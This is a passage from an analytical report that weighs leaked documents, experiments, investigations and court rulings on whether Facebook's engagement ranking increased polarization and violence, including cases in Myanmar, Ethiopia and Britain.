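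That autumn Jonah Peretti, chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that the most divisive posts were going viral. He pointed to one titled "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying", which drew 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people criticizing BuzzFeed or arguing about race. If every comment counted as significant and no share carried any text, the post earned 13,000 × 5 + 16,000 × 30 = 545,000 points before multipliers, the same as 545,000 likes.

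Peretti had a commercial interest, because BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen 13% in the first half of 2018. His complaint also doesn't fully fit the traffic figures. Breitbart, a hard-right news site, lost 46% over the same period and ABC News lost 12%, so the change did not simply benefit partisan publishers.

Political parties had similar complaints. In April 2019, two Facebook researchers reported that one Polish party's social media team estimated its posts had gone from 50% to 80% negative and explicitly attributed the shift to the new algorithm. Parties in Spain told the researchers that harsh attacks on opponents drew the most engagement and that "you use what works". Parties in Taiwan and India told them much the same.

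This evidence is testimony rather than measurement. The Polish figure is one unnamed team's estimate of its own behaviour, and it is easier to blame an algorithm than to admit to running a nasty campaign. Poland also had local elections in 2018 and European and national elections in 2019, so parties might have turned negative anyway. However, parties in four countries and an American publisher described the same incentive, which is what we would expect from the point system.

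If they were right, a randomized test on users would miss most of the effect. Suppose a party writes 100 posts a month and the hostile ones rise from 50 to 80. Users who stay on the old formula still see posts drawn from the same 100, so hostility rises in both groups and the difference between them barely changes. The published election trials of 2020 would also have missed most of such an effect.

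Facebook tested the new ranking in August 2018. People spent less time on the platform, as the company had predicted, but the change slowed the decline in comments and mostly improved the number of people using Facebook each day. The strongest evidence reported about the 2018 change therefore concerns engagement. Facebook could have used the same tests to compare how much hostile content people saw with and without the new ranking, but Hagey and Horwitz report no such result.

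The company also surveyed users repeatedly that summer, and many felt that the quality of their feeds had declined. This counts against the claim that the change gave people what they wanted, but it doesn't show that their feeds became more divisive. People may have missed the videos and news articles that Facebook had demoted.

Data scientists wrote in internal memos that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were "inordinately prevalent among reshares". This finding is useful because the new formula gave reshares extra weight, but it is descriptive and does not show how much more of this content people saw. According to another memo, posts shared by close connections were more trustworthy, and the new formula favoured those too. Staff concluded that the harm from rewarding reshares and comments outweighed this benefit.

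Outsiders could see little of this. In 2019 the tracking company NewsWhip found that articles about abortion, religion and guns had risen on Facebook since the change, but Nieman Lab cautioned that the algorithm might not have caused the rise. Hagey and Horwitz also cite research by the security firm Constella Intelligence, which found that insults and threats on Spanish political pages increased by 43% over 15 months. That period began with the clashes over Catalan independence in autumn 2017, before the ranking changed, so the conflict may explain the increase.

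Facebook's spokesman Andy Stone answered that a ranking change was not "the source of the world's divisions" and that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. That is true of the United States, but the claim in the memos was narrower: the change had made political posts on Facebook angrier. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, addressed that claim more directly when he said that people will find ways to exploit any optimization and that the company employed a team to limit the damage.

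### Removing predicted reshares and comments

That team's data scientists traced part of the problem to a component of the formula called "downstream MSI", which ranked a post higher if the model predicted that people would comment on it or share it as it passed along a chain of reshares. Suppose a user is equally likely to react to a friend's holiday photo and a rumour about vaccines. If the model predicts that the user's friends and their friends would argue about the rumour for days, the downstream component moves it above the photo.

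In early tests, reducing this component for civic and health posts curbed the spread of false content, and Facebook made the change for those topics in spring 2020. According to an April 2020 memo by Anna Stepanov, who led the work, Zuckerberg did not think the company could apply the change broadly. He was open to testing it but would not launch it if there was "a material tradeoff with MSI impact". In August 2021 Facebook announced it was expanding tests that put less emphasis on predicted comments and shares for political content. Backstrom said the company had decided that the drawbacks of relying on engagement outweighed the benefits for sensitive topics such as politics.

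These tests are the best evidence in the leaks about what a ranking objective does. They changed one component and left the rest of the platform unchanged, which studies of outages or deactivation cannot do. Product tests at large platforms are normally randomized, and Facebook trusted the result enough to act on it even though doing so reduced engagement somewhat.

But the tests measured exposure to false content, not hostile content, attitudes or violence. In the grid of treatments and outcomes, they belong in the row for comparisons of ranking objectives and the column for exposure. Hagey and Horwitz don't say how large the reduction was, so it could be 2% or 50%. A small reduction would still have been worth making during a pandemic, but we could infer little from it about how much the 2018 formula had changed what people saw.

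### Why 64% is not an effect

Critics of Facebook's recommendations often cite a figure that predates the 2018 change. *Facebook Executives Shut Down Efforts to Make the Site Less Divisive* (Horwitz and Seetharaman, 2020) described a 2016 presentation credited to Monica Lee, a sociologist at the company. Lee had found extremist content thriving in more than a third of large German political groups on Facebook, most of them private or secret. She wrote that "64% of all extremist group joins are due to our recommendation tools", mainly two features called "Groups You Should Join" and "Discover".

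The words "due to" suggest that without the recommendations, 64% of these joins would not have happened. A count of joins can't show that. It shows the route by which people arrived, and some of them would have arrived by another route, such as a search or a friend's invitation. Suppose 1,000 people join extremist groups in a month, 640 of them after clicking on a recommendation. The effect of the recommendations depends on how many of those 640 would have joined anyway:

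| Of the 640, would have joined anyway | Total joins without recommendations | Joins added by recommendations | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 360 | 640 | 178% |
| 320 | 680 | 320 | 47% |
| 600 | 960 | 40 | 4% |

The share is 64% in every row, and the effect of recommendations could be even larger than the top row shows. If some people who join through a recommendation then invite friends, those friends count among the other 360, even though they would not have joined without the recommendation either.

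The 64% figure is also hard to interpret without the share for other kinds of groups. If recommendations also accounted for 64% of joins to gardening groups, the software was promoting groups in general, whereas a share of 30% would mean that something about extremist groups made the software recommend them more or made people more likely to accept. Horwitz and Seetharaman do not report this comparison, how the presentation defined an extremist group, or what period it covered.

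Facebook could have measured the effect by hiding group recommendations from a random set of users and counting how many extremist groups they joined. The company stopped recommending political groups before the 2020 election, according to *Facebook quietly suspended political group recommendations ahead of the US presidential election*. But the pause applied to everyone, so there was no comparison group, and membership in political groups would have been changing quickly during the campaign anyway.

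The 64% figure still shows that Facebook's software was actively suggesting extremist groups and that many people were accepting the suggestions. That is enough to justify changing the software, whatever the total effect. But the figure does not show how many joins the recommendations caused, although Mozilla's *The majority of extremist group joins on Facebook* and others repeat it as if it did. Joining a group is also well short of committing violence.

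Facebook declined to tell the *Journal* how it had dealt with the problem. A spokeswoman said the company had "learned a lot since 2016" and had strengthened its policies and built a team to limit harmful content. Zuckerberg later said he was not familiar with the study, although he had criticized the *Journal*'s story to employees.

### Slides and rejected proposals

Horwitz and Seetharaman also quoted a slide from 2018: "Our algorithms exploit the human brain's attraction to divisiveness." The slide included a warning that Facebook, if left unchecked, would show users more and more divisive content to hold their attention. Both statements are staff opinion, and the second is a prediction. The staff may have had excellent data, but the quoted sentences contain none.

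Some of the staff's reasoning had stronger support. Under Facebook's metrics, someone who liked, shared or commented on 1,500 posts had more influence on the ranking than someone who reacted to 15. The most active accounts were also far more partisan than ordinary users, and some were active for 20 hours a day, which suggests bots or people working in shifts. This pattern resembles the feedback loop in the laboratory experiment by D'Ignazi and colleagues.

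A team led by Carlos Gomez Uribe, who had run Netflix's recommendation system, proposed to reduce the spread of content that hyperactive users favoured disproportionately. The proposal, called "Sparing Sharing", would have most affected content popular with the far left and far right. Joel Kaplan, the head of policy, objected that it could hurt publishers with enthusiastic followings. Zuckerberg told the team to go ahead but cut the weighting by 80%.

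Kaplan told the *Journal* that he had been trying to bring "discipline, rigor and responsibility" to the process. He and other executives also worried that some proposals would mostly affect conservatives, because Facebook had found more far-right than far-left accounts and publishers behaving badly in the United States. Uribe replied that the imbalance was reversed in other countries.

Documents like these can matter a great deal in court because they are good evidence of what executives knew and decided. But they are a poor guide to what would have happened if the executives had decided differently. For example, nobody ran Sparing Sharing at full strength and compared the results.

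### Carol and the Indian test user

According to Business Insider (2021), a Facebook researcher opened an account in the summer of 2019 for "Carol Smith", a fictional conservative mother in North Carolina. The researcher used it to follow a few pages, including those of Fox News and Donald Trump. *'Carol's Journey'* (NBC News) reports that within two days Facebook was recommending groups devoted to QAnon, a conspiracy theory that Trump was secretly fighting a ring of paedophiles. The researcher had expressed no interest in conspiracy theories through the account and did not join the groups. Facebook banned QAnon groups in October 2020.

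The New York Times' *In India, Facebook Struggles to Combat Misinformation and Hate Speech* describes an account, set in Kerala, India, that another researcher opened on February 4, 2019. The researcher followed every recommendation to join a group, watch a video or visit a page. Three weeks later, the account's feed was full of nationalist propaganda, false stories, gore and hatred of Muslims. The researcher reported seeing "more images of dead people in the past three weeks" than in their whole life before.

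Ten days into the test, a militant attack in Kashmir killed more than 40 Indian soldiers, and India responded with air strikes on Pakistan. The flood of anti-Muslim posts followed this violence, according to *How Facebook neglected the rest of the world*, a *Washington Post* report republished by News India Times. Almost any Indian feed would have filled with talk of war that month, even without algorithmic ranking. The researcher acknowledged that the three weeks were not typical but argued that they showed what could happen in a crisis.

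With only one account, researchers can't separate the effects of the recommendations, the ranking and the war. Comparing its feed with that of a second account that joined the same groups but read their posts in chronological order would have shown what ranking added. Comparing it with the feed of an account that joined randomly chosen groups of a similar size would have shown what the recommendations added.

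The Carol account shows what Facebook offered a new user who did very little, while the Indian account shows what it offered a user who accepted everything, which few real people do. Neither test measured how a person would have reacted to the content.

One account can prove that something is possible, and even one case is awkward for a company that says it tries not to recommend harmful groups. It is harder to judge how common the problem was, partly because reporters are more likely to hear about a striking test than a dull one. Suppose the company recommended QAnon groups to only 5% of new accounts within two days, and employees ran 30 tests with new accounts. The chance that at least one test would produce a story like Carol's is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79%.

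A Facebook spokesperson told the Associated Press that the Indian test had "inspired deeper, more rigorous analysis" of the recommendation system and had led to changes. That analysis would be much better evidence than the test itself, which followed only one account.

### Project Mercury

In 2020 Meta scientists worked with the survey firm Nielsen on a deactivation study called Project Mercury. The study became public in November 2025 through filings in a lawsuit that US school districts brought against Meta and other platforms. People who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison, according to internal documents quoted in Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025).

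Meta stopped the research and did not publish the result. According to the filing, the company said internally that the "existing media narrative" about it had tainted the findings, while one employee privately insisted that they were valid (Carrier Management, 2025). Stone, the Meta spokesman, later said that the study was a pilot that had failed to overcome "expectation effects" (LegalReader, *Lawsuit*, 2025). He meant that people who believe Facebook is bad for them may report feeling better after leaving it, regardless of its actual effect on them.

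The objection is valid, because people who quit Facebook always know they have quit. But it applies to every deactivation experiment, including the published 2020 election trial. People who left Facebook in that trial also reported feeling slightly better, so the direction of Mercury's result is plausible. Meta could have addressed the objection with a better study, for example by paying a comparison group to give up another app that people also think is bad for them.

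Mercury's reported outcomes all measure well-being, so it adds nothing to the evidence on violence or polarization. A study of polarization would face the same objection about participants' expectations, since someone who has read that Facebook divides people might report warmer feelings after leaving it. Mercury is relevant here mainly because it shows a company ending an experiment after an unwelcome result. If companies do this regularly, the studies they finish and publish will make their products look safer than they are, even if each study is sound.

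### Documents from the 2026 trials

Meta's trials in several US states in 2026 made more internal documents public. Those documents have added little evidence on polarization or violence, because most of the cases were about children.

New Mexico won two cases. In the first, over the safety of minors, the internal documents the judge cited are about sexual exploitation and heavy use by teenagers. In one of them, an internal chat from October 2020, an employee wrote that the feature "People You May Know" was responsible for 80% of connections between adults and minors that broke the rules, according to the New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026). Like the 64%, this figure is the share of connections made through a particular route, and it does not measure how many of those adults would have found the same children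 by searching.

The second case was mainly about Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm that had used data harvested from Facebook profiles, but it came closer to this report's subject because the state also claimed that Facebook favoured certain accounts and let violent content spread. In September a jury found that Meta had misled the public in five categories of statements, including those on hate speech and misinformation (Hendricks, 2026, *Potential $219 billion penalty*). Meta won on a few questions. For example, jurors found that the state had not proved that Facebook made false claims about removing harmful content (Schuettler, 2026, *New Mexico jury finds Facebook liable for deceiving users about privacy protections*). The judge set the penalty at $25 billion, the largest in Meta's history (PBS News, 2026, *Meta must pay New Mexico $25 billion, its biggest fine ever*).

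Part of the evidence concerned CrossCheck, a system that gives selected accounts an extra review before Facebook acts against their posts. The number of US accounts on its list grew from 13,500 in November 2020 to more than 799,000 in August 2025, according to *Meta's cross-check list grew 59-fold to 799,000 US accounts by 2025* (Rijo, 2026). Slower enforcement against prominent accounts could leave inflammatory posts up for longer, but the size of the list does not show whether it did. The jury had to decide whether Meta's statements had misled people, not whether Facebook's ranking had made anyone more hostile or violent, so the verdict is not evidence that the ranking had this effect.

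### Who chooses the documents

Leaked and court-released research reaches the public through employees, reporters and lawyers, who each select material for their own purposes. An employee who leaks documents to warn the public will mostly take ones that support the warning. Reporters then quote the most striking lines. Lawyers look for documents that help their clients, so in a case about children, research on teenagers' sleep is more useful to them than research on Polish politics. The Markup's *‘We’re basically pushers’* (2026) describes two such cases in California that were revealing documents embarrassing to the companies. An internal study that found no harm would be less likely to become public this way, though the company would have good reason to present it in its own defence.

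The company makes the first selection by deciding what to study. Meta rebuffed internal efforts to study its effect on teenagers' health, according to documents described in Law360's *Meta Docs Reveal Plan To Discredit Teen-Harm Critic Haidt*. Leaks may increase that reluctance. In a Tennessee trial in August 2026, a senior Meta data analyst testified that the company should not release its user research, according to Law360's *Meta Should Keep Research Internal, Data Whiz Tells Jury*. He said he had learned from a famous leak that people would misinterpret and misrepresent such research.

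He had a point about misinterpretation. People did misread the 64% figure, but partly because it circulated without its method. If Facebook had published its definition of an extremist group, the period covered and the figure for ordinary groups, readers could have judged the number for themselves.

Leaks and lawsuits make the record look worse than the company's research as a whole, while decisions not to study a harm make it look better. There is no reason to expect these opposing biases to cancel out.

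Even a complete set of Facebook's product tests would not fully measure long-term effects. Arvind Narayanan, an expert on social media algorithms who testified for New Mexico, said that Meta commonly ran very short-term experiments and could instead measure value over the long run. A two-week test can show whether people comment more, but it will miss an effect that builds up as users follow new accounts, which is probably how X's ranking influenced opinions, or as political parties learn to write angrier posts.

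### What only a platform can measure

The main obstacle to studying violence is its rarity, but a platform as large as Facebook, which had nearly three billion users in 2021, could overcome it. Suppose Facebook randomly assigned 1% of its users, about 30 million people, to a holdout group without engagement ranking. If one in a million of them committed a political attack each year, the group would have about 30 attackers a year. If ranking doubled the risk, an equally large group with ranked feeds would have about 60. That difference would be about three times its standard error, so chance alone would be unlikely to produce it. An increase of 10%, from 30 to 33, would be too small to distinguish from chance.

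To run this study, Facebook would have to match its users to police records, which would seriously invade their privacy. The comparison would also miss any effect that spreads from person to person.

Randomly assigning whole towns or regions would capture more of that effect, and outsiders could then use public records of attacks without identifying anyone. Platforms already change their ranking in some places before others. Facebook, for example, reduced the downstream component in Ethiopia and Myanmar before Zuckerberg decided against doing so more widely. The company presumably picked those countries because it feared violence there, so comparing them with calmer countries would produce the same bias as comparing towns where officials shut down the internet with towns where they didn't. But engineers also stagger changes for technical reasons unrelated to unrest. If platforms published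 the dates and places of those changes, outside researchers could check whether attacks rose or fell with them.

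## Investigations and lawsuits over particular outbreaks of violence

Without such data, anyone investigating a particular outbreak has to rely on posts, witnesses and company documents. UN investigators, human rights groups and lawyers have investigated the killings of Rohingya in Myanmar, the murder of a professor in Ethiopia, and several mass shootings this way. They have strong evidence that hateful posts were present and that Facebook was slow to remove them, but much weaker evidence that ranking increased the posts' reach.

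### Arguing from a single case

Social scientists call this method process tracing. The investigator breaks the supposed route from ranking to violence into steps, then looks for evidence of each step and for other explanations.

| Step | Evidence that would support it | Rival explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Someone posted hateful content before the attack | Dated copies of the posts | The same event prompted both the posts and the attack |
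| Ranking widened the audience | Logs of how each viewer came to see the post | The account had many followers, or people passed the post on |
| The attackers saw it | Phones, accounts, testimony | They heard about the target offline |
| It changed what they did | Messages, confessions, timing | They had orders or an earlier plan |

The weight of evidence depends on how likely it would be if the rival explanation were true. Suppose an investigator thinks the odds that a killer found his victim through Facebook are 1 to 3, a probability of 25%. Police then find a post accusing the victim saved on the killer's phone. If that would happen in 40% of cases where Facebook was the source and 2% of cases where it was not, the odds rise twentyfold to 20 to 3, a probability of 87%.

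An accusing post on its own is much weaker evidence that the killers found the victim through Facebook. If they did, there must have been a post, but in a civil war people might also post accusations against 80% of the victims whom killers found some other way. The post therefore raises the odds only to 1.25 to 3, a probability of 29%.

Experiments and natural experiments estimate an average effect across many people or places, so they don't explain any particular attack. Case investigations can, but they don't show how often hateful posts lead to violence, because investigators start from places where violence occurred and seldom examine places where equally hateful posts were followed by none. In Myanmar, a case investigation can address the massacres of Rohingya, which Tähtinen's nationwide average could not.

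### Myanmar, 2017

The UN set up a Fact-Finding Mission on Myanmar in March 2017. That August, Myanmar's army began operations against the Rohingya after Rohingya militants attacked police posts. In March 2018, the Mission's chair, Marzuki Darusman, told reporters that social media had played a "determining role" in the conflict, according to Time. The UN Human Rights Council's *Report of the Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Myanmar* (2018), published that August, was more cautious. In a passage quoted by Silicon Republic, the Mission called for an independent and thorough examination of how far Facebook posts had led to violence.

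There is little doubt that the posts existed, and the Mission used them as evidence. Another UN body, the Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar, collected material from 43 Facebook pages for *Anti-Rohingya Hate Speech on Facebook* (2024), which covers July to December 2017. The Mechanism found that the military was behind dozens of seemingly unrelated pages that spread hatred of the Rohingya, according to Prothom Alo's *Myanmar army behind Facebook pages spewing hate speech* (2024).

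The military's role makes it harder to show that the posts caused violence. The army ran the pages and also carried out most of the killing, so posts and killings would have increased together even if no post influenced anyone. Soldiers under orders to burn a village could do so without being persuaded by posts. The posts may have drawn in local civilians or made the public more willing to accept the operation, but each effect would need separate evidence.

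The evidence that Facebook failed to remove hateful posts is also strong. The Mission used Facebook's reporting system four times to flag a post that called a human rights defender a traitor and drew comments calling for his death. Each time, Facebook answered that the post did not break its rules. Facebook removed the post several weeks later, after the Mission turned to a contact at the company.

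Facebook then paid BSR, a non-profit that advises companies on human rights, to assess its role. BSR worked from May to September 2018 and kept editorial control, according to its *Human Rights Impact Assessment* (2018). It concluded that before 2018 Facebook had not done enough to stop people from using its platform to incite violence. Warofka (2018) agreed on the company's behalf in *Facebook actions to prevent misuse of its platform in Myanmar*. *Human rights impact assessment in Myanmar* (2018), a commentary on the law blog Opinio Juris, calls the assessment "anodyne" and disputes news reports that treated it as an admission of fault. Facebook admitted that its safeguards were weak, but did not admit that its ranking algorithm promoted hatred.

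In its summary of *The Social Atrocity* (2022), Amnesty International says that Meta's algorithms "proactively amplified and promoted" content that incited violence, and that the company substantially contributed to the harm. One of the report's more specific pieces of evidence is an internal Meta finding about a video by Ashin Wirathu, a monk known for preaching against Muslims. More than 70% of the video's views came from people who had played a different video and then had this one suggested to them by Facebook.

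The software was therefore recommending Wirathu to people who had not searched for him. But the 70% figure, like the 64% of extremist group joins, shows how people reached the material, not what effect the recommendations had. The 70% figure also covers only one video, not the posts that circulated before the killings.

Much of the remaining evidence about ranking comes from outside Myanmar. Opinio Juris' *‘The Role of Social Media is Significant’* (2018) claims that Facebook's algorithms promoted hate, and cites general reports about angry posts and the study of attacks on refugees in Germany. That study did not measure the effect of ranking. The leaked memos about "meaningful social interactions" also add little, because Facebook introduced that formula in January 2018, months after the massacres. Facebook already ranked its feed for engagement in 2017, but we cannot tell from this which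 Burmese posts the older formula favoured.

Facebook's own records might show how hate speech reached users. The Mission complained in 2018 that the company could not provide country-specific data on its spread. In a later update to its announcement of the BSR assessment, Facebook (2018) said it had preserved data in 2018 and had begun giving it to the Independent Investigative Mechanism. If the data include how each viewer reached a post, investigators could tell which views came from recommendations and which came from a page's own followers.

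The Mechanism prepares files for courts that may prosecute crimes in Myanmar, so it focuses mainly on who committed them rather than on how Facebook ranked posts. Rohingya refugees sued Meta in California in 2021, but a federal judge dismissed the case because they had filed too late. Hate speech persists on Facebook. In a recent year of monitoring, Human Rights Myanmar's *a year of hate speech and Facebook moderation in Myanmar* identified 612 posts on Facebook, Telegram and TikTok that international law allows or requires states to restrict.

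### Ethiopia, 2020 to 2022

The best-known Ethiopian case is easier to trace because it concerns one victim and a few posts. In October 2021, during the war between the government and the Tigray People's Liberation Front (TPLF), a viral Facebook post identified Meareg Amare, a chemistry professor in Bahir Dar, as Tigrayan and linked him to the TPLF. *Facebook Posts ‘Led To My Dad’s Murder’* (Goldberg, 2026) reports that users also published his department and home address. Three weeks after the first post, a group of men followed him home from the university and shot him dead.

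Some of the comments are unusually direct evidence that at least some readers understood the posts as a call to attack Meareg. Gathimba (2026) recounts in *Meta Returns to Kenya’s High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia* that commenters urged others to act quickly and complained that the posts only served to warn him.

Nobody has shown publicly that the gunmen had read the posts. Since they followed him from work, they may not have needed the address. The government had also declared a state of emergency the day before, as Tigrayan forces advanced, and the danger to Tigrayans would have risen that week even without the posts. A useful comparison would be with Tigrayan colleagues who were just as well known but had not been named on Facebook. If nobody attacked them, the posts would be a more likely cause.

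As in Myanmar, there is good evidence that moderation failed. According to Global Witness' *Africa*, Facebook removed neither of the two posts at issue before the murder. Global Witness has also researched the company's failure to detect hate speech in Amharic, one of Ethiopia's main languages. Gathimba reports that a local organization in Meta's "trusted partner" programme complained about harmful posts, and that staff replied that they were not "arbiters of truth". According to MyJoyOnline, Meta said that such content broke its rules, that it had invested heavily in removing hate, and that local civil society groups guided its work in Ethiopia.

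The claim about ranking is again the least certain. *The case Meta has fought tooth and nail to stop*, an update from Foxglove, a legal non-profit that supports the lawsuit, states that Facebook's algorithm promoted the posts. The posts did go viral, but posts can go viral without ranking. Amnesty International's *Ethiopia* quotes Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, who said in 2021 that Facebook was "literally fanning ethnic violence" in places like Ethiopia. Her remark is a judgement about the platform and doesn't measure what happened to these posts.

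Facebook was using the 2018 formula by the time of the war in Ethiopia, unlike during the violence in Myanmar. Gathimba cites an internal document as evidence that Facebook preferred "soft actions" to removing posts because removal might hurt its engagement metrics. But Facebook had reduced the weight of predicted reshares and comments in Ethiopia by 2020. A court would need to know whether that reduction was still in force in October 2021 and whether it covered posts like these.

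Meareg's son Abrham, the Kenyan organization Katiba Institute, and Fisseha Tekle filed the case in Kenya in December 2022. Tekle is an Amnesty legal adviser whom Facebook users had falsely accused of working for the TPLF. The three want about $2 billion for victims. They also want Facebook to demote incitement, starting with the emergency measures it used after the Capitol attack, according to the Katiba Institute's *Court gives go-ahead for landmark case to stop Facebook spreading murder*. Tekle's role means that Amnesty, which published its own long investigation of Meta in Ethiopia, is not a disinterested source on the case.

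Meta argued that Kenyan courts had no authority over it and that its terms of service sent disputes to the United States. In April 2025 the High Court rejected this, because Facebook's posts were being reviewed in Nairobi when the claimants filed. The next hearing, set for November 12, 2026, was about whether the claimants could add new evidence. So almost four years after the filing, the court had not yet considered what Facebook's ranking did. The claimants may not have to prove that the ranking caused the murder, because the court can also decide whether someone has *threatened* a constitutional right.

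### Britain, August 2024

On July 29, 2024, a teenager murdered three girls in Southport, in the north of England. Social media users falsely claimed that he was a Muslim asylum seeker, and over the following week crowds attacked mosques and hotels housing asylum seekers. A House of Commons committee on science and technology reported in July 2025 that false or unfounded claims about the attacker drew 155 million views on X in twelve days. It concluded that recommendation algorithms had helped spread such material. Amnesty examined the ranking code that X had released in 2023 and argued that the code favoured posts likely to provoke heated replies and did not adequately check for harm.

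A total of 155 million views shows very wide exposure, but it combines views from the ranked feed, the chronological feed, searches and shared links. Some of the most prominent accounts, including those of Elon Musk and the far-right activist Tommy Robinson, had so many followers that they would have reached many people without ranking. X could count the views from its "For you" and "Following" feeds separately. Amnesty's reading of the code shows what the formula rewarded, but it doesn't show which posts the formula moved up that week.

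Organizers in Britain also did not depend on a ranked feed to coordinate. They circulated a list of targets on Telegram, which shows messages in the order they arrive.

### What American courts require

In an American injury suit, the plaintiff must usually show that the harm would not have happened without the defendant's conduct, and that the two are linked closely enough for the law to hold the defendant responsible. The second requirement, called proximate cause, depends largely on whether the harm was foreseeable.

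Statistical evidence alone will rarely meet the first requirement. Suppose a platform increases attacks in a region from 100 to 130 a year. Without other evidence, the chance that it was responsible for any given attack is 30 ÷ 130, or 23%. A civil court requires more than 50%, so the platform would have to more than double the attacks. Müller and Schwarz estimated that Facebook accounted for about a tenth of attacks on refugees in Germany, so even if they are right, a victim there would need evidence about the particular attacker.

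The Supreme Court's 2023 decision in *Twitter v. Taamneh* depended on a different requirement. The family of a man killed in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub accused Twitter, Facebook and Google of aiding and abetting the attack. The law they relied on requires a defendant to have knowingly given substantial assistance, and the justices unanimously found that the family had not alleged this. The court treated the recommendation algorithms as part of the platforms' general infrastructure, which matched all kinds of content with users likely to view it. The family also had not alleged that the gunman used any of the three platforms.

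Claimants must also overcome Section 230, a US law that protects platforms from liability for publishing their users' posts. A victim's family sued over the 2015 murders of nine Black churchgoers in Charleston, South Carolina, alleging that Facebook's recommendations had radicalized the killer, Dylann Roof. The suit failed because of Section 230, with a federal appeals court ruling 2–1 for Meta in February 2025. The panel added that the family's allegations would not have established causation even without Section 230, according to MediaPost's *Court Won't Revive Claims Against Meta Over South Carolina Mass Shooting*. The case ended that October, when the Supreme Court declined to hear it.

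Roof gave a different account in his manifesto, writing that a Google search for "black on White crime" had led him to a white supremacist website. His account may be unreliable, and he may also have seen such material on Facebook, but anyone blaming Facebook's recommendations would have to show what they added.

New York's highest court addressed causation more directly in November 2026, in lawsuits over the 2022 murder of ten Black people at a supermarket in Buffalo. Survivors and relatives argued that the platforms' addictive design had helped radicalize the gunman, Payton Gendron. *Social media firms not liable for the 2022 Buffalo mass shooting* (Peltz, 2026) reports that the court ruled against them 4–3. The court dismissed the claims against Meta, Google and Reddit because it found that the murders were not a "natural and foreseeable consequence" of the platforms' design. It also upheld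 the dismissal of claims against Amazon, Discord, Twitch and 4chan, because the plaintiffs had not specified in their complaints what was addictive about those services.

In a footnote, the majority limited its conclusion to cases where the design allegedly harmed the attacker and not the claimants directly. Goldman (2026), in *NY's Highest Court Says Social Media Services Aren't Liable for Buffalo Shooting*, suspects that the majority added this footnote to win the deciding vote. Judge Caitlin Halligan, who cast that vote, accepted that the families had adequately alleged an addictive design but thought that Gendron's long and careful planning broke the causal link to the shooting. She also warned that liability would be very broad if a correlation between social media use and some kind of harmful act were enough to establish it. The three dissenters would have let the case continue and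 pointed to Gendron's diary, in which he called himself an internet "addict". A lawyer for one victim's family said they were considering their options.

These American rulings are poor evidence about whether ranking affected the attackers. The judges decided each case before trial, taking the families' factual allegations as true, so nobody had to produce records of what the feeds had shown. In the Buffalo case, the gunman's own writings point mainly to 4chan, an anonymous forum whose boards normally list the threads with the latest replies first. He could have read the same racist threads there without software predicting what he would like.

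## Why the kinds of evidence disagree

Natural experiments in Germany, Russia and the United States found that social media increased hate crime, at least in some places. Most randomized trials found little or no change in political attitudes. Trials may miss much of what social media does to a society, and natural experiments may exaggerate it, but much of the disagreement comes from comparing studies of different things.

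### Comparing studies within one cell

Leaving aside exposure to content, the grid of treatments and outcomes has eight cells:

| What varied | Evidence on attitudes | Evidence on violent acts |
|---|---|---|
| Internet access | Observational studies | Natural experiments |
| Use of a platform | Natural experiments and randomized trials | Natural experiments |
| Ranking versus no ranking | Randomized trials | None |
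| One ranking objective versus another | Randomized trials | None |

Only the cell for platform use and attitudes contains both kinds of evidence. Elsewhere the methods measure different effects, so their results cannot contradict each other. For example, a platform could increase hate crime in hostile towns even if five weeks without it does not change the average American's feelings about the other party.

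Even in the shared cell, no trial measured the same attitude on the same platform as a natural experiment. The Russian survey linked VK to ethnic hostility, though the interval just included zero. The trials on ethnic attitudes studied Facebook in Bosnia and Cyprus. The study of the Capitol attack linked Twitter to belief in a stolen election, while the 2020 deactivation trial covered Facebook and Instagram and ended the day after the vote. The 23-country trial planned by Rathje and colleagues should allow better comparisons because it will measure attitudes between groups in many kinds of country.

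Studies that use the same method also disagree. *When facts fail* (2018) cites three observational studies that reached different conclusions about the internet's effect on political polarization. One found that internet access increased polarization, while another, based only on Twitter networks, found a decrease. The third concluded that the internet had no effect, because polarization had grown most among the elderly, whose internet use had grown least.

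The grid therefore removes most of the apparent contradiction, but it does not show whether small effects on individuals over a few weeks could add up to large effects on a society over years.

### Interference between users

Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2025) argue in *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* that trials of individuals could underestimate the effects of social media. They describe social media as a complex system, in which interactions between people produce results that nobody could predict by studying each person separately. They identify four problems with these trials that they expect to push most estimates toward zero.

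One is interference, when one person's treatment affects another person's outcome. Felton (2026), in *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms*, defines two effects that interference drives apart. Felton writes about teenagers who quit social media, but the definitions also work for ranking. If Y is a person's hostility toward the other party, then for that person

local effect = Y(only this person's feed is unranked) − Y(everyone's feed is ranked)

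global effect = Y(everyone's feed is unranked) − Y(everyone's feed is ranked)

Suppose ranking raises a person's hostility by 0.02 s.d. through their own feed, and by another 0.06 s.d. through friends who read ranked feeds and pass on what they see. A trial that switches off ranking for a few thousand scattered users would measure a reduction of only 0.02 s.d., because their friends would still have ranked feeds. Felton compares the lone participant to someone who quits smoking in a badly ventilated building full of smokers. Switching off ranking for everyone would reduce hostility by 0.08 s.d.

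Interference can be large. Bak-Coleman and colleagues cite a Facebook experiment in which some American users could tell their friends that they had voted and see how many others had done so. The feature produced about 60,000 extra votes directly and another 280,000 through users' friends, for a total 5.7 times the direct effect. *Causal Estimation of Share-Induced Engagement with Flywheel Effects* (2026) describes a platform's test of a design meant to encourage sharing. A simple comparison of the treated and control groups found no significant effect on engagement, but a method that followed shares from user to user found one. The simple comparison can miss such an effect because people in the control group also receive what treated users share.

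Neither example concerns hostility. In a more relevant design, researchers randomly assigned 1,502 social media users in Indonesia to quit for a month alone, quit with their whole household, or carry on as usual. Mental health improved in both groups that quit (Yaputra, 2026, *Survey Reveals Impact of Social Media on Mental Health*). Felton calls the trial suggestive evidence that quitting together has a larger effect per person, but notes that only about a third of the other household members complied. Nobody has run a similar trial on polarization.

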